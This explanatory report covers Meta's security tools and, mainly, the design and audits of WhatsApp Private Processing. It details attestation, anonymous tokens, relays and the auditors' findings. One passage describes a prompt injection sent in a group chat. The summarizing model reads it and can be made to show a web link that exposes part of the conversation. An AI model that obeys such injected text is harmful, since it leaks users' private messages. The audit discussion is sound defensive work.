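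In *Benchmaxxing*, published in August 2026, CrowdStrike warns that developers optimize for public benchmarks and that the scores then lose their meaning. Another CrowdStrike post, *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, argues that no single public leaderboard can serve both a bank and a hospital, because they face different threats.

There are few later results on CyberSOCEval. In *CT0*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) tested models on 478 of the malware questions in October 2026. When the models wrote out their answers in the usual way, scores ranged from 20.3% for a small open model with 4 billion parameters to 29.7% for an 800-billion-parameter model made by the tester's own company and run at a low reasoning setting. These scores are no better than those from 2025, but they come mostly from one company's specialist models and don't show how the strongest general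 models of late 2026 would do. The 2025 range is therefore a poor guide to what a security team could get from AI today.

### The Llama Defenders Program

Meta opened the Llama Defenders Program to "select partners", who would get a mix of open, early-access and closed tools. The program's website, *Enabling AI Defenders*, lists no criteria for joining. Anyone can download the two benchmarks and the document classifier without joining.

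Meta built the classifier for its own use, to keep sensitive files from leaking. Help Net Security's *Meta open-sources AI tool to automatically classify sensitive documents* describes how it works. A company first writes rules that define labels such as "confidential". The tool then extracts the text from files in Google Drive, uses a Llama model to compare it with the rules, and attaches the matching label to each file. The company can use the labels to block copying or outside sharing, or to keep files away from an AI assistant that searches internal documents. Robin Franklin, a security engineer at Meta, said that text-search patterns had not been good enough. Such a pattern can find a credit card number but would struggle to recognize the plan for an unannounced merger.

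The two audio tools address scams that use cloned voices. Some makers of speech generators hide a watermark in the output, a signal too faint for people to notice. The Llama Audio Watermark Detector looks for these signals. It can be very reliable, but only for audio from generators whose watermarks it knows. A scammer can use another generator, so the absence of a watermark does not show that a voice is real.

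The Llama Generated Audio Detector uses the sound itself, rather than a hidden signal, to detect whether a machine produced a recording, so it can examine recordings from any source. This makes errors more likely, particularly with new generators or poor phone lines.

Zendesk, which makes customer service software, uses the Generated Audio Detector to spot synthetic voices that may be impersonating a customer or an executive. At launch Meta was also working with the phone companies Bell Canada and AT&T to build the audio tools into their systems.

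Meta advertises "industry leading" accuracy for its watermark technology, but its pages on the program contain no error rates for either detector or the document classifier, no results from the three partners and no later news of the program. The missing false positive rate matters most for a company like Zendesk, because almost all callers are genuine and even a 1% rate could produce more false alarms than detected scams.

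## WhatsApp Private Processing: running AI on messages that Meta cannot read

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end. The sender's phone locks each message and only the recipients' phones can unlock it, so Meta can't read the messages its servers pass along. This makes it hard to offer AI features such as group chat summaries. Large language models usually need more computing power than a phone has, so they run on servers. They also need readable text, and with an ordinary AI service, the company that runs the server can read that text too.

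Private Processing, which Meta previewed on the day of LlamaCon, sends WhatsApp messages to a server for AI processing and is meant to prevent Meta from reading them there. Unlike the filters announced the same day, which protect a developer's product against attackers, it has to protect users from Meta, the company that operates it.

### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

On a normal server, the operator controls the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. The operator can use it to read those machines' memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to prevent this. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, takes its definition of a TEE from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. Under that definition, outsiders, including the machine's owner,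 must be unable to read or change the data in use or change the code that handles it.

Meta uses AMD processors with a feature called SEV-SNP. A security processor on the chip creates a separate key for each confidential virtual machine (CVM), which the chip uses to encrypt that machine's memory. The hypervisor can still start and stop the CVM and pass data in and out, but it never receives the key. The language models run on NVIDIA H100 GPUs in a similar confidential mode, with an encrypted channel between the processor and the GPU.

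A phone also needs to know that it has reached a real TEE running the promised software. Remote attestation provides the evidence:

1. As the CVM starts, the chip computes a hash of its startup software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes, and this one is called the measurement.
2. Each layer of software checks the hash of the next, up to the application itself.
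3. When a phone connects, the CVM creates a new pair of keys. The security processor signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of the public key, using a signing key unique to that chip.
4. The phone traces the signature back to AMD's root key, which is built into WhatsApp. It checks that the chip's firmware is recent enough and that the key in the report is the one used for the connection.

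A measurement identifies software but doesn't show whether it leaks messages. Meta therefore has to enter each measurement in a public log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and has committed to releasing the matching software so that researchers can inspect it for leaks. The phone requires Cloudflare's signed proof of the log entry. If any check fails, the phone closes the connection without sending the messages.

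### One summary, from tap to answer

*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the security firm NCC Group, describes what the phone prepares when a user taps a button to summarize a group's unread messages. The package contains the text of the messages in order, each with its sender's display name, plus a random identifier and the phone's country setting. It leaves out photos, videos and any messages that have already disappeared.

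The phone has to prove that it is a genuine WhatsApp client within its daily quota, but without identifying its user. It does this with an anonymous token, which it collects in advance from a Meta service. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, give a simplified version of the mathematics. The service has a secret number *k* and publishes *Y* = *kG*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Points on the curve can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers, but nobody can feasibly work out *k* from *kG*. The phone picks a random string *x*, converts it to a point *H(x)*, and disguises that point with a random number *r*:

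Phone sends: B = H(x) + rG
Service returns: kB = kH(x) + krG
Phone computes: kB − rY = kH(x)

The last step works because *rY* equals *krG*. The phone now has *kH(x)*, which it could not have produced without the service's help. To use the token, the phone sends *x* along with a hash of *x* and *kH(x)*, and the service checks them by repeating the calculation. The service received only the disguised point when it issued the token, so it can't link the token to the account it came from.

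The phone then connects through a relay run by Fastly, another internet infrastructure company, using a protocol called Oblivious HTTP. Fastly forwards the encrypted traffic to Meta without the phone's internet address. Meta's gateway removes the outer layer of encryption, which reveals the token and a second encrypted layer that the gateway can't open. The gateway passes this inner traffic to a CVM, which Meta's load balancer chooses without access to the user's identity. The phone sends the messages only after it and the CVM have completed the attestation through this channel and agreed on session keys that only they hold.

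Inside the TEE, an orchestrator program sends the messages to another CVM, where a language model writes the summary. A separate "output guard" model checks the summary against Meta's standards. Meta recommends the same kind of output filtering to Llama developers, but here it tries not to learn the result. According to Meta, the design also hides the size of the traffic to and from such classifiers, since size could indicate the result.

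The summary returns to the phone under the session's encryption. The CVMs don't write messages to storage or keep them after the session. In a longer conversation with the AI, the phone must resend the earlier turns with each request.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User's phone | Messages, summary and attestation evidence | Whether the logged software is honest |
| Fastly's relay | The phone's internet address; timing and size of encrypted traffic | Messages or summary |
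| Cloudflare's log | Hashes of software, models and prompts | Any user's requests |
| Meta's host machines | Encrypted traffic, its timing and size, anonymous tokens, limited error logs | Messages, or the user's account or internet address |
| The TEE | Messages, display names and summary | The user's account or internet address |

Hess and colleagues warn that an insider might still link a request to a user by comparing when a phone fetched a token with when a token was used, especially in a region with few users. Meta replied that this would be difficult once the service had many users and that it planned to change how phones fetch tokens.

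### Five requirements and three kinds of attacker

In its engineering post of April 29, 2025, Meta set five requirements, and each depends on particular steps in the design.

| Requirement | Meaning | Main steps that serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential processing | Nobody outside the TEE can read messages in transit or in use | Encrypted session and encrypted memory |
| Enforceable guarantees | Tampering stops the service or becomes publicly discoverable | The phone's attestation checks |
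| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can audit the system | Public log and released software |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't single out one user without attacking the whole system | Anonymous tokens and Fastly's relay |
| Stateless processing | No messages remain for a later attacker to steal | No storage, and new keys for each session |

Non-targetability limits the damage if another protection fails. An insider who secretly controlled one machine would receive requests from random users and could not route a particular journalist's messages to it.

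Meta planned for three kinds of attacker: malicious or compromised insiders, outside suppliers with access to parts of the system, and WhatsApp users who target other users. Encryption does little to stop the last group, because their messages reach the model legitimately. Someone in a group chat could send a message containing a prompt injection, which the model would read while summarizing the chat. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that such an attack could expose part of a conversation if it made the summary display a web link.

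### The two audits

Meta hired both firms to examine the system before launch, and both reports are dated August 26, 2025. Six Trail of Bits consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025. They had full access to the source code and assumed attackers could be Meta insiders with physical access to the machines. They found 28 issues, eight of them high severity. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 and partly fixed four. The eight it left unfixed were all rated low or informational.

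NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review in the first half of 2025 and reported 21 findings. By the end, Meta had fixed 16, had not yet fixed one low-risk finding, and had accepted the risk of the other four.

Neither firm found evidence that Meta could read messages during processing or that the system kept them afterwards, but they found ways for a malicious insider to get around the protections. Both noticed that phones obtained the encryption key for Meta's gateway from Meta. Meta could have recognized a user's requests by giving that user a different key from everyone else. Phones now get the key through Fastly. Trail of Bits found a similar weakness in the tokens, since the service could have marked a user by returning a wrong value for *kB*. The service now has to prove that it used the correct *k*.

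Two of the high-severity findings show how attestation can pass when it shouldn't. In one, the signed report showed that a key belonged to a genuine CVM, but not when the CVM had made the report or for which connection. Anyone who broke into a CVM even briefly and stole its key could have kept presenting the old report from an ordinary computer, and phones would have accepted it. Meta fixed this by having the phone send a new random number with each connection. The chip must include that number in the report it signs, and the phone rejects any report without it.

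The other finding was that the measurement did not cover the tables that describe the computer's hardware to the operating system. A CVM reads these tables as it starts and gets them from the host machine, which it isn't supposed to trust. A hostile host could have supplied false tables that exposed the CVM's memory, and the attestation would still have looked correct. Meta replaced the startup program with one that checks the tables against an expected hash, which is now part of the measurement. The auditors found the same kind of gap in a settings file, and Meta now restricts that file to a fixed list of settings with limited values.

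Trail of Bits wrote in an April 2026 blog post, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, that Meta could have caught many of the issues by testing what happens when a component misbehaves. The firm considers them flaws in this implementation rather than in TEEs themselves, and thinks other companies are likely to repeat them.

### Physical attacks and software that outsiders can't rebuild

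Meta only partly fixed two high-severity issues. In one, phones accepted an attestation from any genuine AMD chip, including chips Meta had never owned. SEV-SNP does not protect against every physical attack. Researchers had already extracted signing keys from an older generation of AMD chips by disturbing their power supply, and someone with such a key can sign a false attestation.

Meta responded by publishing the identities of its authorized chips in Cloudflare's log and by watching for unexpected hardware changes. It considers this sufficient for now and plans stronger checks in a future design. Hess and colleagues count it as a partial fix because outsiders still can't confirm that a chip in the log is sound.

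Bakos Lang and colleagues thought physical attacks were unlikely as long as the system accepts only Meta's own devices, because an attacker would need access to the machines, custom tools, expertise and time. Those requirements offer less reassurance about Meta as an organization than about thieves and lone employees, because Meta owns the machines and could obtain the rest.

The hardware risk remains after the audits. In its 2026 post, Trail of Bits points to recently published physical attacks on both SEV-SNP and Intel's equivalent technologies. Meta acknowledges in its current white paper that data passing between H100 GPUs is unencrypted. For protection, Meta relies partly on the speed of those links and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them, while it evaluates newer GPUs that can encrypt the traffic. Bakos Lang and colleagues had judged the original single-GPU arrangement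 safe from this kind of tapping, but warned that a system with several GPUs might not be.

The other partly fixed issue is that outsiders can't fully reproduce the CVM images. A reproducible build lets anyone compile the published source code and get exactly the program that Meta runs. Without one, a researcher can read harmless source code and still not know whether the running program came from it. Hess and colleagues note that changing a single instruction could be enough to add a backdoor. Meta has since automated its builds and tightened its internal checks, which makes it harder for one employee to secretly add malicious code, but outsiders still have to search the compiled software for problems.

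They also have to keep up with a new base image about once a week. Meta gives the software to "eligible researchers" and may hold back a release, typically for up to 90 days, while suppliers prepare security fixes. It keeps the models and their system prompts private. A backdoor could therefore process real messages before anyone found it. The log would contain evidence of cheating, which makes cheating risky for Meta but does not prevent it.

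That evidence depends on Cloudflare, because the log's entries are not mathematically chained together. If Cloudflare and Meta colluded, they could rewrite the log's history. Collusion between Fastly and Meta could reveal who sent a request. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that both suppliers have contracts with Meta and not with WhatsApp's users, so the threat to their reputations is ultimately what restrains them.

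### Launch and expansion

Meta launched Private Processing in 2025 for message summaries and writing help. On May 13, 2026, it announced Incognito Chat, a mode for private conversations with its AI assistant (Chan, 2026, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*). Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* says that even Meta can't read the questions or answers. It also promises Side Chat, which will give users private help with an ongoing WhatsApp conversation. WhatsApp can still see that someone has used Incognito Chat, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026).

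The October 2026 white paper extends the design to calls and media. It also has a section on web search, which raises a new problem because a query normally has to leave the protected environment to get an answer.

The 2025 audits are only partial evidence for these features. Both firms examined message summaries while Meta was still changing the code, and Trail of Bits recommended further reviews as the system developed. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* notes that no court has tested how well the system resists a subpoena. Meta should have no stored conversations to hand over, but it is unclear what else a court might order it to do.

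### The dispute over end-to-end encryption

Some critics object to processing private messages on a server at all. Warmenhoven, an expert quoted by CyberInsider, credits Meta with reducing the risks but says that sending private data to a machine that must read it "always carries an inherent risk". Meta partly concedes this in its white paper, saying that Private Processing uses different technology from end-to-end encryption and needs different guarantees. Meta describes the system as an improvement for tasks where end-to-end encryption is impossible and a phone is not powerful enough.

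The objection is correct in principle. WhatsApp users already have to trust Meta's app, and Private Processing requires them to trust the chips, the server software and the separation between Meta and its suppliers as well. But people who would otherwise have pasted the conversation into an ordinary chatbot are much better off with Private Processing, while those who would simply have read the messages take on a small new risk.

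Meta's main reply is that the feature is optional. Bakos Lang and colleagues confirmed in the app's code that only the user can start a summary, and messages that nobody submits stay on the phones. But in a group chat, the person who asks for a summary also submits everyone else's messages and display names. Meta's Advanced Chat Privacy setting can keep a sensitive chat out of AI features, but the other members have to know about it and turn it on before that happens.
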